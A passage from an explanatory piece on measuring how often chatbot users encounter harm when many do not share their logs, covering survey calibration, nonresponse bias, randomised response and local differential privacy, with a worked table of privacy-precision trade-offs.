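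The company could instead send a short anonymous survey to 400 randomly chosen non-sharers, asking whether they had encountered this harm in the past month. If everyone answered accurately, about 40 would say yes. The combined estimate would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10%, or 7%. The survey's margin of error is 2.9 points, but it applies to only 40% of users, so the margin for the combined estimate is about 1.2 points.

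Survey answers and transcript reviews may not measure the same thing, because users overlook some harms. The company can check by asking a large sample of people who share their logs the same survey question. If 4% of them report a harm that reviewers find in 5% of their logs, users are reporting about 80% of it. If people who don't share notice harm equally well, an 8% rate in their survey answers would correspond to 10% in a transcript review.

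Nonresponse can bias the survey too. If harmed non-sharers were half as likely to answer as other non-sharers, the survey would show a harm rate of 5.3% and the combined estimate would be 5.1%, leaving almost none of the correction.

### Asking for less

Some people withhold data because exposure would harm them. Someone planning to leave a violent partner may have asked a chatbot where to go, and a worker may have asked how to report an employer's crimes. Anonymising the transcript may not protect them, because the details can identify them. Pressing these users to share would improve the estimate but put them at risk. For them, it is better to collect only the answer the company needs, in a form that reveals little about any one person.

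Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, does this by adding chance to the answer. In one version, each person privately flips a coin. On heads, they truthfully answer whether they met the harm. On tails, they flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails, whatever the truth. A yes therefore doesn't prove that the person was harmed. But the company knows how the coins behave, so it can work out the rate for the group:

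share saying yes = 0.5 × harm rate + 0.25

If 30% say yes, the harm rate is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 10%. This is the correction used for a classifier's mistakes, with sensitivity and specificity both at 75%, but here the company knows both figures exactly because it designed the procedure.

Local differential privacy turns this protection into a general guarantee. A user's device adds the random noise before sending anything, so the company never receives the true answer. For any two true answers a and b, and any reply r that the device might send, the design must satisfy

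P(r | a) ≤ e^ε × P(r | b)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the coin example, a harmed person says yes 75% of the time and an unharmed person 25% of the time. The largest ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

The price is precision. The next table assumes a true harm rate of 10% among non-sharers.

| Chance that the reply is true | ε | Margin of error with 400 people | People needed to match 400 direct answers |
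|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a direct question) | No limit | 2.9 points | 400 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 4.7 points | 1,025 |
| 75% (the coin method) | 1.1 | 9.0 points | About 3,700 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 24 points | About 27,000 |

With the coin method, the company would have to survey almost all of its 4,000 non-sharers to match the precision of 400 direct answers. That may be worthwhile if the added privacy persuades harmed people to respond. If it doesn't, the company gets a noisier estimate with the same bias. People also have to trust and follow the procedure, and someone who says no regardless of the coin introduces measurement error.

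Repeating a question weakens the guarantee. If a device answered the same question five times, with fresh coin flips each time, the limit on the ratio would rise from 3 to 3⁵, or 243, and five yeses would be strong evidence that the true answer is yes.

Randomised response is also impractical for very rare harms, because the noise overwhelms the few true cases. For a harm affecting 0.076% of people, the coin method would need about 125 million answers to be as precise as 126,000 accurate direct answers.
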